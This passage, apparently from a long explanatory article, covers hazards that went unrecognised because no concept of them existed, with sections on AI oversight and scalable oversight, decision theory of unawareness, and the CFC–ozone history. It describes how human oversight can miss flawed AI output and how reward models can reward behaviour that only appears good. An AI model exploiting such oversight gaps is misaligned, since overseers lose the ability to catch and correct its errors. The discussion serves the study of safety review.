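# Harms that went unrecognized because no concept of the hazard existed yet

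## Safety review and the hazards it can miss

A safety review is an organized attempt to find out whether a product will hurt people or damage things they value. Regulators, manufacturers and independent laboratories review drugs, chemicals and machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now review their systems too. Reviewers start from the harms they already know about. Several twentieth-century products passed the checks of their day and then caused serious harm of a kind that few people, if any, had thought of. The same could happen with AI systems, which have begun to produce designs, proofs and computer programs that their reviewers could not have written and may not fully understand.

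### What reviewers look for

Specialists distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A hazard is something that can cause harm, meaning injury or damage. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is in given circumstances. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* defines risk as hazard times exposure, where exposure means how, and in what concentration, a person or other organism comes into contact with a substance. Gasoline is the same hazard in a sealed can as in a puddle beside a lit stove, but the risk from the puddle is much higher.

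*Hazard and Risk*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), describes a process of first looking for hazards and then determining the level of risk from each. If nobody finds a hazard in the first step, nobody estimates its risk in the second, which is different from rating the risk as low.

An endpoint is the specific harm that a test or study looks for, such as death, cancer or a birth defect. A pathway is the chain of causes from a product to an endpoint. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses "pathway" more narrowly, for the air, soil or food through which a substance reaches people, and calls the chain of events inside the body a "mode of action". Latency is the time between exposure and visible harm. It may be minutes for a poisonous gas and decades for a smoker's lung cancer. A test that ends too early will miss the harm even when the testers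 know what to look for.

A chemical's safety review usually has four steps, which the EPA traces to a 1983 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. Assessors first identify which harmful effects the substance can cause, using studies of people if there are any and studies of animals if not. They then work out how the effects grow with the dose, measure or estimate how much of the substance people will encounter, and combine the results into a judgment of the risk.

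The result of the second step depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Suppose rats show no harmful effect at doses up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Assessors generally divide that figure by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. This gives 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day, which they treat as probably safe over a lifetime. The starting figure is based on the "critical effect", the one that appears at the lowest dose. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* states the assumption that if the critical effect does not occur, no other effect of concern will occur either. It also states that toxicity research "typically focuses on testing for a limited number of adverse effects", since nobody can study all of them. The assumption is sound enough for effects that researchers have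 measured, but it is a guess for any others. The hundredfold margin may cover an untested effect that begins at a somewhat lower dose, but it gives no protection against damage that does not depend on the dose in anyone's body.

Refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners, are one example. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a standard that sorts them into safety classes using data on toxicity and flammability. Class A1, according to the trade publication Refindustry, means low toxicity and no spread of flame. An industry guide, AHRI's *Chemical Physical and Environmental Properties of A2L Refrigerants* (2023), counts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) among the A1 refrigerants. Those ratings are accurate, but governments have phased out CFCs because they damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet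 light. When the EPA reviews a substitute today, it also considers ozone depletion, global warming, local air quality and effects on ecosystems. Reviewers could not have checked for ozone depletion before chemists worked out that a refrigerant might cause it.

### How people review AI systems

Human judgment shapes AI systems well before any formal review. Many systems that write text or code are trained partly on people's ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare the system's outputs and mark which they prefer. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an unrated output. They then adjust the original system so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the general technique as turning human judgments into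 reusable evaluators. Reuse saves a lot of labor, but the reward model will not learn to penalize problems that the raters fail to notice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that errors of judgment can pass into the system this way, so that training rewards behavior that only appears good.

Formal review comes later and usually covers the model as a whole, because a widely used model produces far too many outputs for people to inspect one by one. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides the work into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

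In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commits to assessing "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It currently recognizes four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model itself. Staff write threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about, and then run evaluations to see whether a new model could contribute to it. This closely resembles chemical review, with the threat model as the proposed pathway and the deaths or damage as the endpoint. Even a named category may lack good tests. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more in that category than evaluation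 beforehand.

OpenAI supplements the list with other checks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026), on how far models behave as their developers intend, puts the company's fixed tests under the heading "Measuring known risks". It also describes monitoring models during training and use, and adversarial auditing, a form of stress test. The company's incident plan includes reports from users, regulators and the press, so OpenAI can still learn of a harm outside the four categories, though the harm may already have happened by then.

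Older industries go further and require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal but concedes that arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants are hard to make for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### Output beyond expert ability

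Superhuman output is a design, plan, proof or program that the best human experts could not have produced in practice. Some of it is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find, and developers have successfully trained models on problems where a simple rule can score the answer. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that each new task of this kind needs an answer, a test or some other criterion. No one has a rule that certifies a new chemical compound as free of every kind of harm, because writing that rule would require a list of every kind of harm.

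Where no such rule exists, an evaluator (a person, a team or an AI-assisted team) has to judge whether an output is good and safe. An experienced engineer reading a colleague's design can usually say why each part is there, and becomes suspicious of a part that seems to have no purpose. That habit is much less useful when the design is beyond the engineer's own ability, because a strange feature may be a mistake or may be what makes the design better than anything people have built.

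*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An expert's ability to understand code is of little use in a review if the expert doesn't read it.

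Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which has the better case. In process supervision, people or trained models check the individual steps of a system's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the rating method by using AI to help humans evaluate AI, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. People first train systems on tasks simple enough to rate directly. Those systems then help people rate a more capable system on a harder task. Developers use the new ratings to train a new reward model, which they can use to build better helpers for the next round.

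Suppose an AI system proposes a new refrigerant. One helper predicts whether the compound is poisonous, another whether it burns, and another how it will behave in a compressor. A person who could not evaluate the molecule unaided then rates the proposal using the helpers' reports. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this method as decomposing hard evaluation problems into "simpler subproblems that humans can supervise and recombine". However, someone has to choose the subproblems, unless a helper can raise a concern that nobody assigned to it.

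There is still little evidence on how well these methods work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank them for AI agents in practical use, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system in four games, including a debate and a hunt for flaws hidden in code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but every method's rate declined as the overseen system grew stronger.

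Shi and colleagues studied AI help more directly by giving 3,957 questions, on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, to 416 human raters and to AI models. Without help, panels of three people correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that one model got wrong. When people could choose from a short list of answers that the model suggested, the share fell to 20.6 percent. With a second model, which helped by breaking the question into parts, the share fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, because the raters did better on questions that the model got right. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference, but the pattern raises doubts about any method that relies on people to catch the errors of the AI assisting them.

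Both experiments deal with mistakes that somebody could recognize. Shi and colleagues chose questions with reliable answer keys, and the overseers in the games knew what they were trying to detect. An evaluator who misses a flaw hidden in a million lines of code still knows what that kind of flaw is, and might find it with more time or better tools. But a chemist in 1930 could have tested a CFC for toxicity and flammability indefinitely without learning anything about ozone. Economists and philosophers call the chemist's position unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.

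It is unclear which of these situations serious harm from superhuman output would resemble. The harm might be an obvious failure, such as a drug that kills laboratory animals or a program that destroys its users' files, and existing checks would have a good chance of stopping it. Or the output could pass every check because no evaluator has a concept of the harm it would cause.

Four products from the last century offer some evidence of how safety review can miss hazards. CFCs came into use around 1930 as nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerants, and chemists did not describe how they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere until 1974. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Drug companies did not routinely test for such defects at the time. The makers of leaded gasoline knew in the 1920s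 that lead was a poison, but researchers did not show until decades later that small amounts of it could lower children's intelligence. Doctors knew by about 1930 that asbestos dust scars the lungs, but established only later that it also causes cancer.

How well these cases fit the description is disputed. Physicians warned the public about lead in gasoline almost as soon as it went on sale, and critics of thalidomide's makers have long argued that tests available at the time could have exposed the danger.

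## What it means to have no concept of a hazard

A hazard is unconceived if no one has yet formulated its endpoint or pathway, so no one can ask about it or test for it. Formulating a possibility means having it in mind clearly enough to state it, even as a guess. Someone who wonders whether a new varnish could make people deaf has formulated that hazard, even if they have no evidence and no one listens. A hazard therefore stops being unconceived when someone first thinks of it, which may be long before anyone proves it.

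People may lack a concept of the endpoint, such as a disease that no doctor has described, or they may know the injury well but have no idea that a particular product could lead to it. An unknown pathway does not always make a hazard unconceived. A laboratory can discover that a chemical gives rats tumors without knowing how, because its staff examine the rats for tumors anyway. An unknown pathway makes a hazard unconceived only if people would have to know the pathway to think of looking for the endpoint.

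### Five situations that resemble it

Suppose a company sells a spray that makes coats waterproof. Trials with several thousand wearers show that it gives about one person in 200 a rash. Reviewers know the odds of this risk and can decide whether to accept it. Chemists also suspect that the spray builds up in fish. They recognize this possibility but don't know its odds, because nobody has measured the buildup and any figure would be a guess.

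The economist Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls these two situations risk and ambiguity, and distinguishes both from unawareness. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of a century of hazards, uses nearly the same categories: risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The agency's examples of ignorance are CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974, and mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, before 1959. It classes asbestos as a risk from 1965 onwards, so a hazard can move from ignorance to risk within a few years.

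Three other situations are easy to confuse with ignorance, especially in hindsight:

- **Some specialists know.** Vets who treat caged birds know that compounds like the one in the spray kill them. The reviewers are toxicologists who have never spoken to such a vet.
- **Nobody ran the test.** A standard test would show that the droplets damage lungs. The company skips it because the label tells people to use the spray outdoors.
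- **Somebody knew and dismissed it.** The factory doctor reports that workers are losing their sense of smell. Managers file the report and go on selling.

Suppose that rain washes the spray off coats and into the ground, where it kills a soil microbe that several crops need and that no biologist has discovered. The reviewers would have had no expert to consult, no test to run and no warning from anyone. The European Environment Agency's case studies include both harms that nobody could have foreseen and harms about which officials ignored warnings that the agency describes as "loud and late".

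### Why unawareness is not probability zero

Reviewers often express their opinions as probabilities, but they assigned no probability to the hazard from the soil microbe, which is different from assigning it a probability of zero. A probability function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every proposition in some set. If the set contains two propositions, it also contains their negations, their conjunction ("both") and their disjunction ("at least one"). When the numbers represent a person's credences, or degrees of belief, the set can include only propositions that the person can formulate, so any other proposition gets no number, not even a low one.

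Giving a hazard zero credence is a strong opinion. A reviewer whose credence in soil damage is zero should be willing to bet anything she owns against it, while one who has never thought of soil damage has no such confidence and might find the idea quite plausible when she hears it.

The two reviewers also respond differently to evidence. Under the standard rule for learning, called conditionalization, a person who learns that E is true sets her new credence in a hypothesis H to P(H and E) divided by P(E). If P(H) was zero, then P(H and E) was zero too, so the new credence is zero whatever E is. Failed harvests all around the factory would therefore not change the credence of the reviewer who started at zero. The unaware reviewer might hear about the harvests, think of the soil for the first time and take the idea seriously at once. Conditionalization cannot describe that change, because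 it only revises credences in propositions a person already considers. Philosophers call the addition of a new possibility awareness growth.

### The result of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to fit unawareness into their usual models of knowledge. Such a model starts with a list of states, each a full description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. "The spray damages soil", for example, is the set of all states in which it does. For each state, the model specifies which events a person knows to have occurred and which she is unaware of. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that models of this kind leave no room for unawareness if one accepts four assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable:

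1. If a person is unaware of an event, she does not know that it has occurred, and she also does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. She may know that she is overlooking something, but not what.
3. If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. She knows anything that is true in every state. Logicians call this necessitation.

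Suppose the reviewer is unaware of soil damage. By assumption 3, she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so by assumption 1 she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of soil damage. But by assumption 2, the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of soil damage" is true in every state, so by assumption 4 she does know it. This contradiction means that she cannot be unaware of soil damage, and the same argument works for any other event.

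The obvious solution is to drop necessitation, since a person who has never thought of soil damage can hardly know every truth about it. Dekel and colleagues therefore tried a weaker assumption, that a person who is aware of an event knows at least the trivial truths about it, such as that if it occurs, it occurs. But this assumption implies that anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

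Standard economic models of knowledge use the same list of states, or descriptions of the world, for both the economist and the person being modeled. But someone who is unaware of soil damage should have descriptions that leave it out. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) allows for this by using several lists, some more detailed than others, so a person may reason with a less detailed list than the economist's.

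Some later authors think the 1998 result proves less than its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that some states in a model are there only to represent what a person imagines, and they see no reason why the assumptions about unawareness should hold in those states. They construct a standard three-state model in which a person is unaware of something without contradiction. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation fails for anyone who is truly unaware, and proposes a revised version.

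The dispute is about which mathematical models can represent unawareness, and everyone in it accepts that unawareness exists. Whoever is right, a safety reviewer faces the same problem. If she draws up a table of possible harms with probabilities that add up to one, the table will omit any harm she has not thought of, and estimating the other probabilities more carefully will not reveal it.

### How a list of hazards grows

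The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson use the term "limited awareness" for any failure to take in the full range of relevant possibilities. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness is deliberately broad, covering both a momentary lapse of memory and the position of someone living before anyone had the concept of an electron. Unconceived hazards belong with the second case, in which the concept does not yet exist.

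*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, describes two ways in which awareness can grow, called refinement and expansion. A person going to the cinema expects the film to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. In refinement, she realizes that the language might be easy or difficult, and each of her old possibilities splits in two, so that "French thriller" becomes "easy French thriller" and "difficult French thriller". In expansion, she realizes that the film might be a drama. Her old possibilities don't split, but she discovers that her list was incomplete and adds new ones. A safety reviewer refines her list of hazards when she divides poisoning into sudden and gradual poisoning, and expands it when she thinks of soil damage for the first time.

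Philosophers disagree about whether expansion is a separate process from refinement. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (De Canson, 2024) defends the refinement view, which holds that the list of possibilities always included a catch-all, "something I have not thought of". For example, a person with a wrapped book thinks that it might be a novel, a book of poems or something else. When she first hears of short stories, she splits "something else" into short stories and a smaller "something else". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, because the new possibility was in the catch-all from the start.

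Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all entry for "everything else" makes sense. The phrase seems to have meaning only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness does not have. They also want a model that can describe people who never suspect that their list has gaps. For people who do, they accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for whatever the person thinks she may have left out rather than every remaining possibility.

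De Canson argues that people often have good evidence about propositions whose content they don't know, in reply to the common complaint that nobody could assign such propositions a sensible probability. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental writing, "something else" may be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that nobody has thought of the true one yet. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has made a similar case about what he calls unconceived alternatives.

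De Canson's later paper *On Algebra Relativisation* adds an argument from betting. Without a catch-all, the probabilities of the listed possibilities must add up to one. The filmgoer is then certain that the film is a thriller or a comedy, and should be willing to bet her life on it merely because she cannot name another genre. The subjective catch-all helps only if she suspects a gap in her list.

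This objection is hard to answer in safety review. A reviewer who divides all of her credence among three listed hazards is in effect certain that there is no fourth, and few reviewers would claim that. But de Canson's view does not give the reviewer the missing concept. She can assign a probability to "something else" and take general precautions against surprises, but she cannot design a test for a hazard she has no concept of. A hazard can therefore be unconceived even for a reviewer who is sure that her list is incomplete.

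### A worked example

Suppose two reviewers assume, for simplicity, that a waterproofing spray will cause exactly one serious problem, and each divides her credence over what the problem will be. One keeps a catch-all for problems she hasn't thought of, and the other does not. A colleague then suggests that the spray might damage soil, and both reviewers give that possibility a credence of 0.10.

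| | Poisoning | Fire | Allergy | Soil damage | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With catch-all, before | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | not listed | 0.20 |
| With catch-all, after | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No catch-all, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not listed | not listed |
| No catch-all, after | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 | not listed |

The reviewer with the catch-all takes the 0.10 for the new hazard from "something else" and keeps her other figures the same. The reviewer without one has to take it from the hazards she already listed, by multiplying each figure by 0.9. Her total credence in the three original hazards drops from 1 to 0.90, although she has learned no new fact about the spray. She had been overconfident, and she couldn't have seen this from her table.

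Nothing about the spray itself justifies 0.20 as the starting figure for "something else". The reviewer might base it on how often earlier products caused harms that nobody had listed. Steele and Stefánsson describe a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that works similarly, with the figure depending on the person's past experience of limited awareness.

Both reviewers keep poisoning, fire and allergy in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. This follows a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call Reverse Bayesianism, which requires that new possibilities leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule does not hold in general. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise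 party, which makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship. Something similar could happen with the spray. A compound that kills microbes may well harm people too, so a reviewer who thinks of soil damage might reasonably raise her figure for poisoning relative to fire. If so, leaving out soil damage had also distorted her estimates of the hazards she did list.

### Whose concept is missing

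A concept can be missing from one reviewer's mind, from a whole profession or from everyone's. Fritz and Lederman distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. Their example of inattention is the police inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story who overlooks that a dog did nothing in the night, but understands the point as soon as Holmes mentions it. A checklist would help a similarly inattentive reviewer, but nobody can put an item on a checklist without having the concept. An evaluator who misses a flaw in a million lines of code has trouble with processing.

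A hazard is unconceived only if nobody has a concept of it, though it may look unconceived to a profession that lacks a concept others have. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but the idea did not become widely known until the 1970s. The Icelanders who chose between hydropower and imported coal did not consider the effect because they were unaware of it.

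Knowledge that exists in pieces is harder to classify. Schipper gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows about a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by $20, and a potential buyer knows about a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of what the other knows, so neither can see that the two might cancel out. Knowledge of a hazard can be split in the same way. A chemist may know that a pipe sealant slowly releases a certain compound, while a marine biologist knows that the compound stops oysters from forming shells. If they never share what they know, nobody has formulated the hazard.

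This hazard is unconceived by the definition because nobody had put the ideas together by that date, even though all the facts were available and a lucky meeting would have revealed it. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish new combinations of familiar concepts from entirely new concepts, such as the electron once was. This distinction still matters for prevention. The European Environment Agency recommends removing obstacles between disciplines and drawing on local as well as specialist knowledge. These measures might bring the chemist and the biologist together, but they would help much less with a microbe that nobody has discovered.

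### Harm that people feel but cannot name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice" refers to a "gap in our collective interpretive resources" that puts people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experiences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University after repeated unwanted sexual advances from a professor. Wood had trouble explaining to an official what had happened, because the concept of sexual harassment did not yet exist. In the 1970s, women with similar experiences compared them and named the pattern.

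Bartlett (2022) notes in *Children and Marginalization* that Fricker first wrote as if no one at all had the missing concept, and that philosophers have since debated how wide such gaps are. Fricker's cases also involve unfairness, because the gap exists partly because society excludes a group from shaping shared ideas, whereas people can lack the concept of a hazard even when no one has been excluded.

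The larger difference is that Wood felt the harm. She could complain about it, however badly the available words fitted, and other women could recognize what she described. People cannot feel a tumor in its first years, so they have nothing to describe. In some cases between these two, people feel ill but have no reason to connect the illness with a product. Listening to complaints can reveal a felt harm before anyone has a name for it, but a harm that nobody feels yet will stay hidden until somebody takes a measurement that detects it, perhaps for another purpose.

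### Four questions

To decide whether a past hazard was unconceived, one can ask four questions about the period when people were using the product:

1. Did anyone know of the endpoint?
2. Did anyone know of the pathway from the product to the endpoint?
3. Did a usable test exist?
4. Did anyone raise the alarm?

In these questions, "anyone" includes specialists whom the reviewers never consulted. A hazard is most clearly unconceived when the answer to all four questions is no. A hazard with a familiar endpoint also qualifies if the other three answers are no. If people knew the separate links of a pathway but nobody had connected them, the answer to the second question is no.

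A test is usable only if reviewers could have run it at the time and it would have lasted long enough to reveal the harm. A yes answer to the third question suggests neglect more than a missing concept, even if nobody knew how the product caused the harm.

A warning shows that someone had a concept of a hazard only if it was about the same harm. A doctor's warning that a spray causes rashes, for example, doesn't show that anyone had thought of it harming the soil. Once someone warns about the soil, the concept exists, even if few people listen. Whether the concept existed can therefore differ between two harms from the same product, and between two dates for the same harm.

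## Chlorofluorocarbons: an unknown route to harm

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Of the four products, they come closest to being an unconceived hazard. Skin cancer, the main injury people came to fear from them, was a familiar disease, but the route from CFCs to the disease ran through a layer of the atmosphere that refrigerator makers had no reason to think about, and it depended on a cycle of reactions that chemists had not yet worked out.

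### Why an inert gas seemed safe

Early refrigerators circulated dimethyl ether, ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride through closed pipes. If a pipe corroded or broke, the fluid escaped into the room and, depending on the compound, could catch fire, explode or poison people. CFCs removed these dangers. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had made the first one in 1891. According to *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020), he filed no patent because he saw no commercial use for compounds that reacted with so little. Around 1930, a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley realized that this inertness made CFCs suitable as refrigerants.

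The reasoning was sound for the hazards it considered. Burning is a reaction with oxygen, corrosion is a reaction with metal, and many poisons work by reacting with molecules in the body. A gas that reacts with almost nothing is unlikely to burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers soon used CFCs to propel hair spray, blow bubbles into foam rubber and dissolve other chemicals. CFCs also seemed ideal for putting out fires, since they would disappear afterwards without damaging anything.

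Production of the two main compounds, CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), grew about fortyfold, from about 20,000 metric tons in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to manufacturers' reports cited by Schummer. Much of the gas went straight into the air. Spray cans released it by design, and a repairman working on a broken refrigerator would begin by opening a valve to let the fluid evaporate, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's textbook chapter *A Mystery Solved*.

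### How ozone forms and how chlorine destroys it

An ozone molecule consists of three oxygen atoms, while ordinary oxygen has two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, a calm layer of air between roughly 15 and 50 kilometers up. In 1930 the British scientist Sydney Chapman explained how sunlight keeps it there, using four reactions:

1. O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
2. O + O₂ → O₃
3. O₃ + ultraviolet light → O₂ + O
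4. O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

Ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, each of which can join another oxygen molecule to form ozone. In reaction 3, the ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things on the ground. This breaks the ozone apart, but the loose atom usually joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone again. Only reaction 4 removes ozone permanently, and it is slow because ozone is much scarcer than oxygen. The amount of ozone in the stratosphere levels off when ozone forms as fast as it is lost, so a substance that speeds up the loss but not the formation will leave less ozone.

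Near the ground, almost nothing removes CFCs from the air. They barely dissolve in rain, they don't react with other gases there, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere lacks the short wavelengths that could break them. They therefore spread around the world and drift slowly upward, surviving for somewhere between 40 and 150 years by the first estimates. In the stratosphere they meet ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometers, which splits off a chlorine atom:

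CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then goes through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine appears on both sides and cancels out, so the overall result is O₃ + O → O₂ + O₂. This is the same as Chapman's reaction 4, but the route through chlorine is much faster. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, so the same atom can destroy one ozone molecule after another. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who discovered the threat from CFCs, calculated that a single chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before it left the stratosphere.

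The harm depends on each chlorine atom destroying ozone repeatedly. If each atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, a ton of CFCs could remove at most about a ton of ozone. The ozone layer contains roughly three billion tons, so a year's production at the 1974 rate would have removed less than 0.03 percent of it, and sunlight would have replaced the loss. Molina and Rowland first estimated that the damage would be negligible, but changed their minds when they worked out what the chlorine atom did after its first collision.

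Because CFCs drift upward slowly, those released in one decade may do their damage in later ones, and the damage would continue for many years even if all production stopped at once.

### Knowledge in separate fields

Chapman's reactions predicted more ozone than scientists inferred from the ultraviolet light reaching the ground, which suggested that something else was destroying it. Laboratory experiments showed that several substances could catalyze ozone's destruction. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the prospect of fleets of supersonic airliners flying through the stratosphere made the question urgent. Researchers first suspected water vapor in the exhaust but found it had little effect. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that nitric oxide destroys ozone catalytically, and in 1971 the American chemist Harold Johnston warned that supersonic aircraft would put it directly into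 the stratosphere.

These ideas received wide press attention, particularly after physiologists pointed out that a thinner ozone layer could mean more skin cancer. Researchers also suspected chlorine, but the sources they had considered seemed minor, and they worried mainly about hydrogen chloride from the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. They had identified the right catalyst but did not know that people were releasing far more of it from spray cans and refrigerators.

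James Lovelock, a British scientist who worked from a home laboratory, invented the electron capture detector in the late 1950s. It could eventually detect a gas at one part per trillion. In 1970 he used it to find CFCs in air arriving over western Ireland from the Atlantic. The gases came from industrial countries and seemed to last, so he thought they would be useful for tracing the movement of air masses. He proposed to measure them on a voyage to Antarctica, but a British funding agency turned him down because its experts believed nobody could measure such small amounts. He went anyway and found CFCs throughout the voyage south.

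Lovelock published the results in 1973, commenting that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". He wrote this although he probably knew more than anyone else about where CFCs were in the atmosphere, and the work on catalytic ozone loss was already in print. His remark was wrong about CFCs but accurately described what scientists had thought of by then. Schummer likewise finds that nobody imagined any threat from such inert compounds at the time of the voyage.

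Lovelock also compared his figures with those of Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the largest producer. The amount in the air was about the same as factories had released, so very little had broken down. The Lawrence Hall of Science says Rowland heard about this comparison during a coffee break at a scientific meeting, while Schummer says he read Lovelock's paper. Both may be true. Rowland, who worked at the University of California, Irvine, knew enough about how sunlight acts on molecules to expect that CFCs would break up somewhere.

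Rowland recalled in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive substances since 1956, to let him study what became of CFCs instead. Molina joined his group that fall and took on the project. Neither man had a background in meteorology. They finished in about four months because other scientists had already published nearly all the data they needed: how much CFC was in the air, how fast the relevant reactions ran, and how gases move between layers of the atmosphere. They added some laboratory measurements of how strongly CFCs absorb ultraviolet light. Their paper reached *Nature* in January 1974 and appeared in June. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen.

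### When a reviewer could have flagged the hazard

A reviewer who wanted to warn about CFCs and ozone would have needed to know that ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, that a catalyst could thin the ozone layer, that chlorine was such a catalyst, and that CFCs last long enough to carry chlorine into the stratosphere. Chapman's work supplied part of this knowledge in 1930, just as CFCs were coming into use. The idea that human activity might destroy ozone catalytically became prominent only around 1970, and the evidence that CFCs persist worldwide appeared between 1971 and 1973. A reviewer could therefore have made an informed guess from about 1970 or 1971 and given a well-supported warning from 1973.

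| Period | Endpoint known? | Pathway known? | Usable test? | Alarm raised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1969 | Yes, skin cancer | No | No | No |
| 1970–1973 | Yes | No, only separate links | Only a calculation that nobody had thought of doing | About aircraft and rockets, not CFCs |
| From 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The start of the middle period is debatable. Some of the laboratory work on catalysts dates from the 1960s, and a reviewer in 1935 could at least have asked where an almost indestructible gas would end up. But no instrument at the time was sensitive enough to track it through the atmosphere. Even if she had guessed that it would rise into the ozone layer, the chemistry of her day gave her no reason to expect more than a trivial loss of ozone.

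Another obstacle, according to Schummer, was many chemists' belief that they could learn everything they needed to know about a compound from its molecular structure. The structures of CFCs are simple and were well known, which created what he calls an "illusion of perfect knowledge and safety". It did not occur to chemists that the capacity to destroy ozone could be a property of a compound, because it appears only in a particular part of the atmosphere.

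From 1970 to 1973, the knowledge existed but was divided among chemists who studied reaction rates, atmospheric scientists who studied ozone, and James Lovelock, who had a detector and was interested in winds. Schummer notes that the barrier between chemistry and meteorology was still very large. Someone who read across those fields might have made the connection a year or two sooner, as an AI system searching the literature perhaps could today. The delay was short compared with the four decades before it, but it still mattered because production was growing so fast. If output grew at a steady rate between 1945 and 1974, the last four years accounted for roughly two-fifths of all the CFCs produced by 1974.

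Molina and Rowland needed only four months because they could draw on research that others had done over the previous forty years, much of it for purposes unrelated to refrigerants. Their speed is therefore a poor standard for judging the earlier decades.

### A ban based on a prediction

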